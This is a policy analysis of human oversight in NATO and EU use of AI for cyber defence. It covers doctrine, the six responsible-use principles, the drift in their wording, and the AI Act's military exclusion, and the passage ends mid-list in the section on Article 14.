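# AI Principles in NATO and EU Cyber Defence: Resilience, Transparency and Human Oversight

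## How NATO and the EU organise cyber defence, and what human oversight means there

Cyber defence means protecting military and allied networks by finding intruders, containing them and restoring service. Two organisations shape how European states do this. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states, including the United States and Canada. The European Union (EU) is a political and economic union of 27 states, 23 of which also belong to NATO. Both have promised to use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly in military affairs and have begun using AI models to protect networks.

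Anyone who wants to put an AI cyber defence system into service under those promises has to start by establishing who owns the network. The owner decides what the system may do and answers for its mistakes, and most of the argument about which rules apply depends on who that owner is.

### NATO's networks and the Allies' networks

NATO itself owns few forces and almost none in cyberspace. In the Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*, Alexander Crowther, a retired US Army strategist, explains that NATO defends its own networks and the Allies, as NATO calls its member states, defend theirs. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the alliance's founding text, requires each Ally to be able to defend itself, and NATO applies this to cyber defence as well. NATO helps weaker Allies build up their defences, and it can send a rapid reaction team if the North Atlantic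 Council, where the member governments take decisions together, approves.

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) looks after the alliance's common networks. According to its own page, *Cyber Defence*, it supplies secure IT and security services across the "NATO Enterprise", roughly the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. The NATO Cyber Security Centre guards the networks day to day from the military headquarters at Mons in Belgium. Deschide.md's *Un important oficial NATO trage un semnal de alarmă* quotes a NATO official's figure of thousands of attacks a month on NATO headquarters. At their 2024 summit, the Allies agreed to develop the centre into a larger Integrated Cyber Defence Centre by 2028. NATO was still building it in May 2026, as Digi24's *NATO avertizează că IA reduce drastic termenele de reacție* reported.

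The military side has a separate staff, the Cyberspace Operations Centre. It coordinates what NATO does in cyberspace, fits the Allies' own cyber capabilities into NATO's plans, and advises the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's top operational commander. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020), the agreed guidance on how the alliance plans and runs such operations, describes these tasks.

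NATO doctrine defines defensive cyberspace operations as "defensive actions in or through cyberspace to preserve friendly freedom of action in cyberspace", and offensive ones as actions that "project power to create effects which achieve military objectives". NATO as an organisation conducts defensive operations. For any offensive operation, it depends on an Ally to volunteer under an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies, and the volunteering state keeps command of its own people throughout.

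Under NATO's doctrine, if NATO wants an effect beyond its own systems and the networks it has authorised access to, it must go through the same voluntary arrangement "irrespective of whether the intent is defensive or offensive". NATO can delete an attacker's malware from its own server, but reaching into the attacker's rented server in another country to delete stolen files is a matter for an Ally, even if the purpose is defensive. An AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools) therefore needs a hard boundary at the edge of the authorised network, because following an intruder past that edge would take it outside NATO's authority.

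The boundary is clearer in doctrine than in the physical networks. At its Cyber Defence Conference in November 2026, NATO acknowledged that its ability to communicate and move forces increasingly depends on civilian and commercial infrastructure outside military control, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). A defensive action on a NATO network can therefore affect a company's equipment, and the company's home state may have its own position on that action.

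### The EU's many bodies

Member states keep even tighter control of defence in the EU. *The Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Nexus* (Csernatoni and Mavrona, 2022) notes that the EU's founding treaties leave defence to them, and finds the EU's own roles in the field badly fragmented. The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) is the best available guide to who does what. It starts from the principle that member states have primary responsibility for responding to any incident that affects them.

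Most of the EU bodies on that map are civilian. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, organises exercises, pools reports from national sources and provides the secretariat for two networks of national authorities. One links technical response teams, and the other, EU-CyCLONe, links the officials who manage large crises and brief politicians. The Council gives ENISA a role in preparation and response but not in detection. ENISA helps states handle incidents on request, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity Act* page. That may change, since the Commission has proposed a law under which ENISA would issue early alerts and support responses to ransomware, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*. The EU body most similar to NCIA is CERT-EU, which coordinates the response when someone breaks into an EU institution's systems.

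On the military side, the European Defence Agency, which helps states develop military capabilities together, supports a network of national military emergency response teams called MICNET. The Record reported that defence ministers from 18 member states approved it in 2022. The EU Military Staff, part of the EU's diplomatic service, supplies military expertise and intelligence, mainly for EU missions abroad.

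The EU also wants its own military cyber hub, the EU Cyber Defence Coordination Centre, and has begun to set one up. The EU's foreign policy chief told the European Parliament in January that her service would create a "nucleus" by reallocating existing staff and money, to track cyber threats to EU military missions (Kallas, 2026, *Answer given by High Representative/Vice-President Kallas*). Anything larger would have to compete with other priorities. The nucleus builds on a project by Germany, France, the Netherlands and Hungary, which had put a team of 11 in Brussels. *Development of EU military cyber defence capability enters a new stage* (Hungarian Defence Forces, 2026) reports that the project's leaders handed over their files on 10 June and that recruitment had begun. The centre is meant to provide situational awareness, and nothing in its published remit gives it command over national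 cyber teams.

The national teams' performance is harder to judge from outside. The European Commission surveyed their progress in its *EU Cyber Census 2025* (2026) but classified everything except the executive summary.

### One intrusion, from alarm to recovery

About 1,300 specialists from 29 Allied and partner countries took part in Cyber Coalition, NATO's main cyber defence exercise, which ended in Tallinn on 4 December 2026. In one of its main scenarios, participants investigated a compromised counter-drone system, according to Fakti's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026). In a hypothetical version of this scenario, an intruder uses a stolen password to plant malware on the server that feeds radar tracks to the system.

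**Detection.** The first sign of an attack might be a login at an odd hour, or a server sending data to an unfamiliar address. Software that learns a network's normal traffic and flags departures from it was already widespread in 2022, according to Csernatoni and Mavrona. General-purpose language models are a newer addition. OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. According to Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), the tasks OpenAI named included "detection engineering", which means writing and tuning the rules that raise an alarm.

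Someone now has to triage the alarm, working out whether it is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. According to NCIA's *Cyber Security* page, the agency treats every reported incident as normal priority unless the person reporting it marks it urgent or an emergency, or the agency's own teams rate it significant or major. NCIA uses OpenAI's models to investigate suspicious activity, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, and Daybreak's models can also take malware apart to see what it does. But the seriousness of this incident depends on whether the drone defences are on duty tonight, which network traffic doesn't show. The people running the operation need to tell the analyst or the model.

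**Containment** is the step that can do damage. Defenders can block the stolen account, cut the server off from the internet or unplug it. NATO's 2020 doctrine distinguishes between "isolate", which means breaking the connection between the attacker and the malicious code, and "contain", which means stopping the code from spreading. Isolating the server might leave the radar feed running, while unplugging it blinds the drone defences. By 2022, commercial products could take some of these steps automatically. There is less evidence of this on NATO's live networks. OpenAI's list of what NCIA does with its models covers reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, validating vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes, but not containment. The announcement therefore gives no reason to think that a model cuts machines off by itself. Training has gone further. In Crossed Swords,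 a 2026 exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre, participants built and deployed AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping people in charge.

During recovery, the defenders remove the malware, restore the server from a clean copy and close the hole that let the intruder in. The hard part is doing this without interrupting ongoing activities, as participants in Cyber Coalition had to. The public evidence for AI is strongest for closing holes. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, and all four now have fixes, according to Asianet Newsable's *NATO Leverages OpenAI Tools to Strengthen Global Cybersecurity Networks*. Software maintainers assessed 88 findings, and 95 per cent were genuine, according to a joint report by ENISA and CERT-EU. That is a good rate, but it covers only findings that reached a maintainer. It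 also measures skill at reading code, so it is little guide to how often the same models would mistake a legitimate user working late for an intruder.

NATO's Cyber Security Centre carries out these steps on NATO's own networks, and each state's own team does so on its national military networks. If an EU institution is attacked, CERT-EU coordinates the response. CERT-EU and NATO's centre exchange information and have had a technical agreement since 2016.

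### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe whether a person must approve containment first, and the stolen account example illustrates two of them.

With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. If the AI flags the account as compromised, the account stays open until the duty analyst agrees to block it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The AI blocks the account at once and alerts the analyst, who can unblock it if the officer turns out to be logging in from a hotel. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. An example is a filter that drops malicious traffic within milliseconds, which network defenders have used for decades. People still choose the filter's rules and review its record afterwards.

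The labels apply to individual actions, and one product may need all three. It might drop hostile traffic unsupervised (out of the loop), block ordinary accounts while an analyst watches (on the loop), and wait for permission before it touches the drone server (in the loop). "On the loop" is the easiest to claim falsely, because it is true only while somebody is watching and the action can be undone. If nobody is at the desk at three in the morning, the human is out of the loop, even if the manual says otherwise. Blocking an account can qualify because an analyst can unblock it, but wiping a disk cannot. The speed of modern attacks creates pressure to let the system act first. NATO's senior cyber official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, said in May 2026 that defenders may have only minutes to fix a flaw after finding it, Digi24 reported.

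The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners have carried on that debate for more than a decade, largely at United Nations talks in Geneva, without agreeing on a definition of the term. Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026), in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for commanders from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, call for a human in or on the loop where the stakes are high, and list meaningful human control separately, among the ethical considerations.

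The terms are worth keeping separate because in, on and out of the loop describe where a person stands in relation to an action, while meaningful human control concerns whether that person understands what the system proposes, has time to think, and can refuse. An analyst who approves a block every four seconds is in the loop, but few people would call that meaningful control. A commander who decides beforehand which accounts the system may block, and checks the results every morning, may have more real control even though the system acts alone. The stakes also differ from those in the weapons debate, which is about force against people. Most containment leaves someone without email for an afternoon, though the drone server example shows that the effects can be more serious. A requirement that demands "meaningful human control" without naming the actions or the level of oversight for each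 leaves the supplier to decide what it means.

### Which texts bind whom

Promises about human oversight turn up in texts of very different force, and people quote them as though they were all rules.

The North Atlantic Treaty and the EU treaties bind the states that ratified them, and the EU treaties leave defence to the member states. The EU can also legislate. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, while a directive obliges each state to reach a result through its own law. NATO has no legislature, and its operations come under international law and the domestic law of the participating nations, as NATO acknowledges in the preface to its cyberspace doctrine.

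NATO set out its six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in a 2021 political strategy, which is a promise between governments. Governments can embarrass each other for breaking such a promise, but no court will enforce it. Council recommendations play a similar role in the EU. The crisis blueprint is a Council recommendation, so it often uses "should", although many of the duties it describes come from binding laws that it cites.

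Doctrine ranks below strategy. NATO's 2020 doctrine is "intended primarily as guidance" and "does not restrict the authority of commanders". The Allies agreed to it through a standardisation agreement, but two of them recorded objections. The United Kingdom does not accept that international law contains a separate rule against breaching another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the existing ban on intervention. The United States announced that its personnel would follow American doctrine wherever the text failed to match NATO's higher-level doctrine. Officers from two Allies in the same operation may therefore be following different doctrine.

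A technical standard is often the hardest of these texts to ignore. Crowther's example is Federated Mission Networking, the set of IT and security standards that lets national networks join up for a NATO operation. NATO sets the standards, and anyone who connects has to meet them. A ministry can interpret a principle loosely for years, but equipment that fails the standard cannot connect. A system that meets every condition for connecting can still do something that the law of the state operating it forbids, such as reaching into a civilian company's server abroad.

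## Finding what NATO's texts require

None of NATO's six main public texts on AI and cyber operations requires an analyst to approve a containment action before an AI takes it. The texts, which use looser wording, are the 2020 cyberspace doctrine, the 2021 AI strategy, the 2022 plan for autonomous systems, the revised 2024 AI strategy, and the Alliance Digital Strategy and Ankara Summit Declaration, both from 2026.

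NATO has published only summaries of its two AI strategies and its autonomy plan, so a rule missing from a summary may exist in the restricted version. Anyone cleared to read the restricted versions should do so before writing a specification.

### The cyberspace doctrine predates the AI policy

NATO's cyberspace doctrine, AJP-3.20, does not mention artificial intelligence, automation or autonomy between its preface and its glossary. NATO issued it in January 2020 and adopted its first AI strategy the following year. A commander deciding whether an automated tool may disconnect a drone-defence server therefore has to reason from rules that NATO wrote for people.

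Some of those rules carry over fairly well. Before a cyber operation, commanders, planners and operators must understand the legal framework and the authority they are acting under, and NATO considers it essential that they consult a lawyer who knows the field. Software can do neither, so whoever sets the tool's permissions has to do both beforehand. NATO also expects commanders to weigh the effect they want against the risk, which "demands a deliberate decision on how risks should be treated". The doctrine does not specify when they must make that decision, so a commander could make it weeks earlier for a whole class of actions, such as blocking ordinary user accounts. NATO lists a "standing authority or policy" among the things on which the authority to act may depend. That leaves room for pre-authorisation, or permission given in advance for a defined action under defined conditions.

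The doctrine is less helpful on speed. NATO warns that an action in one country can have digital effects in several others within milliseconds, and that an effect on a single router can cascade. It advises commanders to understand how networks depend on each other, which assumes they have time to look. A passage on design is more useful. NATO notes there that engineers can make the effects of a cyber operation temporary and reversible, and presents this as one option among others. Reversibility is nearly essential for a tool that acts before anyone has reviewed the action, because the only correction left is to undo it.

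There is some doubt about whether Edition A of AJP-3.20 is still in force. The standards seller SAI Global lists it as superseded, a label it applies when a new edition has fully replaced the old one. The entry gives an unexplained date of 16 February 2022 and names no successor. Other evidence suggests that Edition A is still current. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* (2026) summarises a paper by Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch of the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, and her former colleague Karine Veersalu. Their paper describes a review of the doctrine as ongoing, and ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, dates the current edition to 2020. The British government, which publishes many NATO doctrine documents, offers Edition A on its page for *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations (AJP-3.20)*. The change log on its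 collection page, *Allied Joint Publications (AJPs)*, runs to April 2025 and shows no later edition.

Edition A is therefore the newest public edition and most likely the one in force, and the catalogue entry is probably a mistake. NATO's standardisation database holds the authoritative record and is worth checking, because a new edition would be the natural place for rules on AI.

The parent doctrine is much newer. NATO issued Edition D of AJP-3, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, in August 2025. Neither its summary of changes nor its table of contents has an entry for AI. It defines command as "an intrinsically deliberate, human activity", tied to personal responsibility and accountability. Under its rule on delegation, commanders may delegate authority but always keep the responsibility, and nobody can pass on more authority than they received. NATO wrote this about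 officers. Applied to software, it means that a tool's permissions cannot exceed the authority of the officer who switched it on, and that this officer is responsible if the tool blinds the drone defences.

Mission command, another part of AJP-3, transfers badly to AI agents. Under mission command, a superior explains the outcome they want and leaves the method to the subordinate. This depends on mutual trust, built through shared experience, and on subordinates who are willing to take responsibility for what they choose to do. An AI agent cannot take responsibility, so an order that suits an experienced captain may be far too loose for an agent.

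### What the six principles ask of a cyber defence tool

In NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in 2021, the alliance and its member states promise that any AI they build or consider deploying will follow six Principles of Responsible Use at every stage of its life. The principles apply to all types of AI application, so they cover cyber defence tools even though NATO wrote no separate version for cyber. Their requirements are easiest to see in a specific tool, such as one that monitors a headquarters network and can block user accounts.

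*Lawfulness* means that people develop and use the AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law "as applicable". The blocking tool probably raises privacy questions most often, since it reads the logins and traffic of everyone in the building. International law becomes important if the tool's actions reach a machine abroad. According to ComplexDiscovery's account of the Tallinn paper, most Allies would probably treat an operation as a breach of sovereignty if it does substantial harm on another state's territory, but not if its effects are negligible. States judge cases in between on their scale, impact and severity. A tool with a second to act cannot make that judgement, which is another reason to keep its permissions inside the authorised network.

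Under *responsibility and accountability*, people must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". NATO did not specify who is responsible. For the blocking tool, the possibilities include the analyst on shift, the commander who authorised automatic blocking, the official who approved the tool for the network and the company that built it. To meet this principle, the tool's owner has to name a responsible person for each kind of action before the tool goes live. Otherwise, the analyst on shift will tend to get the blame, because their name is in the duty log.

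Under *Explainability and traceability*, applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The analyst needs to see why the tool flagged a password as compromised, for example because the same account logged in from two countries within an hour. An investigator needs enough of a record to reconstruct the event months later. NATO mentions review methods, sources and procedures, as well as verification and validation at NATO level, national level or both. The public wording does not require owners to keep logs or set a minimum period for storing them, so the owner has to establish both rules.

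*Reliability* is the most concrete of the six principles. Applications must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and NATO and the Allies must test their safety, security and robustness within those use cases across the life cycle. A filter that drops known malicious traffic meets this requirement easily. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) fits less well, because the same model can review code, summarise an incident and, with the right software tools, disable an account. The owner has to treat each of those jobs as a separate use case with its own tests. Good results in finding software flaws would not count as evidence that the model can be trusted to disable accounts. Because testing must continue throughout the life cycle, the owner ought to test again when the supplier updates the model.

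*Governability* is the principle closest to a rule on human oversight. It calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction". People must also be able to detect and prevent unintended effects, and to step in when a system misbehaves, for instance through "disengagement or deactivation". For the blocking tool, somebody must be able to withdraw its administrator rights, not just close the program, and must know how to do so at night. The principle does not include the power to reverse what the system has already done, so if the tool has locked out 200 officers, they stay locked out after it is switched off. A careful owner would add reversal to the specification, along with a plan for defending the network while the tool is off.

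*Bias mitigation* matters for network security too, although NATO's own examples are biases against gender, ethnicity and personal attributes. A tool that detects unusual behaviour depends on its training data to define what is usual. If most of that data came from large national contingents working office hours in Belgium, the tool may flag an officer from a small contingent who logs in from home, and that officer would lose access more often than colleagues for no good reason. Comparing false alarms across nationalities and jobs before the tool is allowed to block access would reveal this with fairly little effort.

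### "Appropriate" human-machine interaction

The phrases "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" appear in none of the six documents. Read literally, the 2021 principles permit all three arrangements. An AI that blocks accounts by itself can satisfy the governability principle if someone can notice that it is misbehaving and turn it off, even if only the next morning.

This makes sense in cyber defence, where requiring a person to approve every action would forbid even ordinary traffic filters and give the attacker time to act while an analyst reads each request. NATO also wrote the principles for every kind of AI, from logistics software to targeting aids, and no single arrangement for human oversight would suit all of them.

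Three of the six principles in NATO's AI strategy depend on the word "appropriate", which NATO has not defined in public. The word qualifies the level of judgement and care, the degree to which people can understand the system, and the interaction between human and machine. Two officers can therefore disagree completely about whether a person should approve each block made by the same tool, and both cite the strategy accurately.

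In its 2022 autonomy plan, NATO confirmed that the six principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI. The outcomes the Allies wanted included a "shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems" and the ability to manage "different levels of autonomy" across connected systems. So in 2022 the Allies were still working towards a common vocabulary for levels of autonomy, and the public version of the plan does not define the levels. For lethal autonomous weapons, NATO promised to follow guiding principles that states had endorsed in 2019 under a United Nations weapons convention. It made no equivalent promise for autonomous cyber tools, but it said it would put the six principles into practice for autonomous systems that use AI, partly through the Data and AI Review Board, which it set up that year.

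By 2024, NATO had begun to describe human oversight as an open problem. The revised AI strategy listed "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that merit NATO's attention, along with the difficulties of using civilian products in a military setting. Three years earlier, NATO had declared that clear human responsibility "shall apply". It had not withdrawn that commitment, but the 2024 listing suggests that it had not settled how the commitment works when a person and a machine share a task.

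### From "in accordance with" to "with consideration for"

NATO's language about the principles has changed as its interest in using AI has grown. In 2021, the Allies and NATO committed themselves to AI "in accordance with" the principles. In its 2024 strategy, NATO kept that phrase and asked for use cases "adhering to" the principles, but it now also thought it vital to use technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible", where applicable.

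NATO's *Alliance Digital Strategy*, from January 2026, uses different wording, stating that the wide use of AI in NATO's digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated, with consideration for" the principles. The word "shall" now applies to spreading AI rather than to following the principles. A requirement to act in accordance with the principles would rule out a system that conflicts with one of them, whereas an official can give a principle full consideration and still decide that speed matters more.

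The drafters may have meant no change at all by these three words. Elsewhere in the same strategy, NATO lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among the priorities it "shall" pursue, and nothing in the text repeals the 2021 commitment. But NATO describes the Digital Strategy as the capstone of its digital rules, with strategies on particular topics underneath. If the AI strategy is one of those, the looser wording is in the higher-level document, and an official who wants to move quickly could quote it.

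What NATO plans to measure gives an indication of its priorities. The Digital Strategy names several indicators of progress, including gains in operational effectiveness from AI and from automated help with decisions. None of those named measures how well systems follow the six principles. NATO says it will define more indicators later and promises mechanisms to assess compliance with its digital rules, so this gap could close. For now, project managers can show a result on a published indicator by deploying an AI tool quickly, but not by delaying it to fix a problem with explainability.

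The strategy also calls for experiments on the principle of "fail-fast, learn-faster", and for adapting the accreditation process by which NATO approves systems for operational use. This is sensible in a test laboratory, but riskier for a tool that blocks accounts on a live headquarters network, where the first people to discover a failure are the users it has locked out.

The declaration from NATO's July 2026 summit in Ankara has one clause on AI, which says, in a sentence about a shared military cloud, that the Allies are "adopting powerful AI models". It does not mention the principles. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the declaration has only six paragraphs and also covers Ukraine, Iran and defence spending. Still, it was issued by heads of state and government, which makes it the most senior of the six statements, and a reader who began with it would not learn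 that NATO had attached any conditions to AI.

| Text | On the Principles of Responsible Use | On people's role |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace doctrine, 2020 | Predates them | Commanders take a "deliberate decision" on risk |
| AI strategy, 2021 | Allies and NATO commit to AI "in accordance with" them | "Appropriate human-machine interaction"; power to deactivate |
| Autonomy plan, 2022 | They apply to autonomous systems that use AI | Allies should manage "different levels of autonomy" |
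| Revised AI strategy, 2024 | Adoption "in accordance with" them | Accountability in human-machine teaming needs attention |
| Digital Strategy, January 2026 | Wider use of AI "with consideration for" them | Training for staff who work with AI |
| Ankara declaration, July 2026 | No mention | No mention |

### What binds NATO bodies and what Allies may ignore

NATO's texts apply differently to a NATO headquarters network, an Ally's own military network, and a national network that has joined others for a NATO operation.

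NATO's texts are strongest on its own network. Under the Digital Strategy, NATO's bodies "shall strive" to achieve its vision and objectives and apply its principles, which could mean that they must apply the principles or only that they must try. Oversight is internal, with the heads of NATO's bodies coordinating under the Secretary General and a committee on digital policy reporting progress to the North Atlantic Council. The most useful commitment is an earlier one from 2021, when NATO promised that it "will conduct appropriate risk and/or impact assessments prior to deploying AI capabilities". Anyone judging a tool on a NATO network can therefore ask to see the assessment, and it would be hard to justify not having one.

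An Ally may set aside the Digital Strategy on its own network, because nations are only "advised and strongly encouraged" to align with it "where appropriate". The 2021 principles carry more weight because the Allies committed themselves to them by name. But NATO describes them as "a baseline for Allies", acknowledges that some states already have their own principles, and says that its version does not supersede existing obligations. An Ally could let an AI contain intrusions on its national network without human monitoring and still claim to follow NATO's public texts, provided it could switch the system off and argued that this level of human interaction was appropriate. The Ally's own law might forbid this, and for most states national law is the more serious constraint.

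The advice in the Digital Strategy "becomes mandatory for all Nations" when they connect to the federated networks that NATO sets up for political consultation and for its operations. The strategy's line on AI covers AI in NATO's digital services and requires only consideration of the principles, so little more than that becomes mandatory. NATO says the rule is meant to ensure that forces and digital systems can work together from the outset. NATO therefore seems more likely to refuse a connection because a national system uses the wrong data format than because its AI's decisions cannot be explained.

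NATO doctrine adds little obligation, and some states have put in writing which doctrine prevails when NATO's conflicts with their own. Danish Defence based its joint doctrine for military cyberspace operations on NATO's and adapted it to Danish circumstances. Both doctrines apply when Danish forces plan or carry out cyber operations under NATO, but the Danish one prevails where they differ. If NATO ever adds a rule on AI to AJP-3.20, Danish officers will need to check it against their own doctrine first.

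### The American directive on autonomous weapons

People looking for firmer requirements often turn to the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which has covered autonomy in weapon systems since 2012. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and sets out procedures for testing and for senior review of certain weapons before development and again before fielding.

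The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not cover the blocking tool. The 2012 version excluded cyberspace systems, and the January 2023 revision still excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so a purely defensive network tool would be exempt on both grounds. The Pentagon can amend the directive without consulting NATO or the EU, so a supplier who relies on the exemption should check the version in force at the time.

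The exemption means only that this directive's review procedures do not apply. NATO's principles extend to all types of AI application, so an American cyber tool on a NATO network still comes under them, along with American law and any other policies the department applies to AI. American officials also chose the word "appropriate" for the directive, despite its detailed rules, and left the level of human judgement to depend on the weapon and the circumstances.

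### Are soft norms worth having?

NATO's AI principles are political promises that no court enforces, which lawyers call soft norms. NATO's own wording supports the case against relying on them. The 2021 text allows an Ally to verify its own systems at national level. The public texts do not require an Ally to report a system that fails a principle, and they name no official who can stop one from going into service. Because "appropriate" is undefined, it is hard even to establish that a breach has occurred. A government could therefore make all these commitments in good faith without changing the tools it buys.

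A binding rule with outside inspection would probably have left NATO with no common text in 2021, because NATO decides by consensus and its members, then 30, closely guard the details of their military networks. The stated purpose of the principles was more modest than enforcement. NATO wanted coherence, so that the Allies' systems could work together, and it expected the principles to be the foundation for "more detailed AI best practices". The principles also give the Allies shared terms, so a German officer can ask a Portuguese colleague how a tool meets the governability principle and expect to be understood. Officials can also cite them when a supplier is reluctant to build an off switch.

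Some evidence suggests that a vague NATO commitment can become more precise. At their 2014 summit in Wales, the Allies recognised that international law applies in cyberspace, but did not explain what that meant in practice. By early 2026, 17 Allies had published their own positions on how it applies and the EU's common declaration covered 10 more, according to ComplexDiscovery. The other five, Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, had published nothing. The positions agree on many points, including that a cyber operation can count as a use of force if its consequences are comparable to those of a conventional one.

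The parallel with AI is encouraging but imperfect. International law already bound these states in 2014, and they only had to explain how they read it, whereas the AI principles create no legal duty to interpret. More than a third of the 27 positions exist only because the EU issued a declaration on its members' behalf. The process also took over ten years. NATO adopted its AI principles in 2021, and by 2026 its cyber defenders were using OpenAI's models. If governments went another five years without publishing their interpretations, the way these tools are used would settle what "appropriate" means before the governments did.

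Whether the principles matter therefore depends on whether NATO and the Allies turn them into requirements that someone can check. A certification standard, which the Data and AI Review Board has worked on, could set such requirements, but a contract can do so sooner. In the contract, the tool's owner can specify which accounts the tool may block by itself, who can withdraw its rights, how quickly an analyst must be able to reverse a block, and which changes to the model require a new test. Each of these terms applies one of NATO's principles in a way that lets the owner check whether the supplier has complied.

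## Finding what EU law and policy require

NATO's AI principles are not legally binding, so buyers of cyber defence tools have to turn them into contract terms. The EU can pass laws, and its AI Act of 2024 includes a detailed rule on human oversight. However, that rule does not cover military networks, and it covers few cyber defence tools on civilian ones. On the military side, the EU has policies, funding conditions and voluntary guidance, none of which contains a binding rule on whether a person must approve a containment action.

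### The EU's policy on cyber defence

The *EU Policy on Cyber Defence*, which the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief issued in November 2022, is the EU's main statement on the subject. It is a communication, so it announces plans and asks governments to act but creates no legal duties.

The policy treats AI mainly as a means of finding and sorting information. It calls for linking national security operations centres, the teams that watch networks around the clock, into multi-country platforms that would use AI to spot attacks on civilian networks early. This plan later fed into the Cyber Solidarity Act. AI is also expected to help military missions handle information that arrives from many sources in different formats and classifications. Elsewhere, the policy lists AI with encryption and quantum computing among the technologies that deserve research money.

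None of these passages deals with human control. The policy has no rule on who approves an automated action, who can reverse one, or what a system may do when nobody is watching. Its date explains much of this. The Commission published the policy three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and pictured software detecting attacks and people responding to them. But the policy also points to EU funding for "real-time threat hunting and responsive operation capabilities", and a program that hunts intruders in real time would need little change to lock them out.

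The policy is more useful on how civilian cybersecurity law relates to military networks. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires organisations in important sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. It excludes defence, so the European Commission promised to help governments write non-binding recommendations for their armed forces, modelled on the directive. Defence companies are still covered by NIS2 unless their government exempts them. A company that supplies a military tool may therefore have a legal duty to secure its supply chain, even though the recommendations for the army using the tool are not binding.

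The policy relies on NATO for standards. National cyber defence systems should follow Federated Mission Networking, and the EU "will strive for compatibility" with NATO's concepts and doctrine as far as possible. NATO's public cyberspace doctrine has no rule on AI, so an EU planner who follows this advice will not learn when a person must approve an action.

Later EU texts have called for more military AI without settling how people should oversee it in cyber defence. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025) explains that in a March 2025 white paper on defence readiness, the Commission and the foreign policy chief grouped AI, quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare as one of seven priority areas. Clapp, a researcher at the European Parliament, also reports that the Parliament adopted non-binding resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 and on military AI more broadly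 in 2021. Its members wanted people to stay involved in command and control, and individuals and states to remain legally accountable. On cybersecurity, the Parliament's special committee on AI urged the EU to build strong AI-powered defences, so the Parliament's concern about human control seems to have been mainly about weapons.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the EU's general law on AI and sets obligations according to risk. It bans a few practices outright. It places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and lighter ones on systems such as chatbots, whose users must know they are dealing with a machine. It places few obligations on most other AI systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it.

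Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the AI Act if they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who uses it. It covers a private company that runs an army's security operations centre, but not a defence ministry that uses AI for something unconnected with defence. It also covers a system that is not on the EU market if its output is used in the EU only for those purposes, such as an American service that analyses a base's network traffic in the United States and sends the alerts to Belgium.

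The legal reason for the exclusion is that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Torregrosa Basco (2026) explains in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, that the Act's drafters also considered public international law the better framework for the use of force. There was also a commercial reason, as some governments objected late in the negotiations that the draft would make European companies less competitive. Clapp singles out France, which wanted as few restrictions as possible on AI in defence.

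The word "exclusively" brings many tools back under the Act. If someone uses a military system for a civilian, humanitarian or law enforcement purpose, the Act applies to that use. Even temporary use is enough, as Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify points out in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026). When an army adopts a civilian product, modified or not, its military use falls outside the Act, but a company that sells the product for both purposes must still comply as its provider.

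If an army's cyber team lent its containment tool to a city council after a ransomware attack, the AI Act would apply for the length of the loan, because the council's payroll and parking systems are not military. Whoever put the tool to civilian use would have to ensure it complied. A government might argue that the attack threatened national security, in which case the exclusion would apply again. The Act does not define national security, so this could be hard to settle during an emergency. A team that expects to lend its tools should get legal advice beforehand.

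*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It changed several paragraphs of Article 2 but left the military exclusion as it was.

### What Article 14 demands, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The provider may build these measures in, leave some for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

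- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
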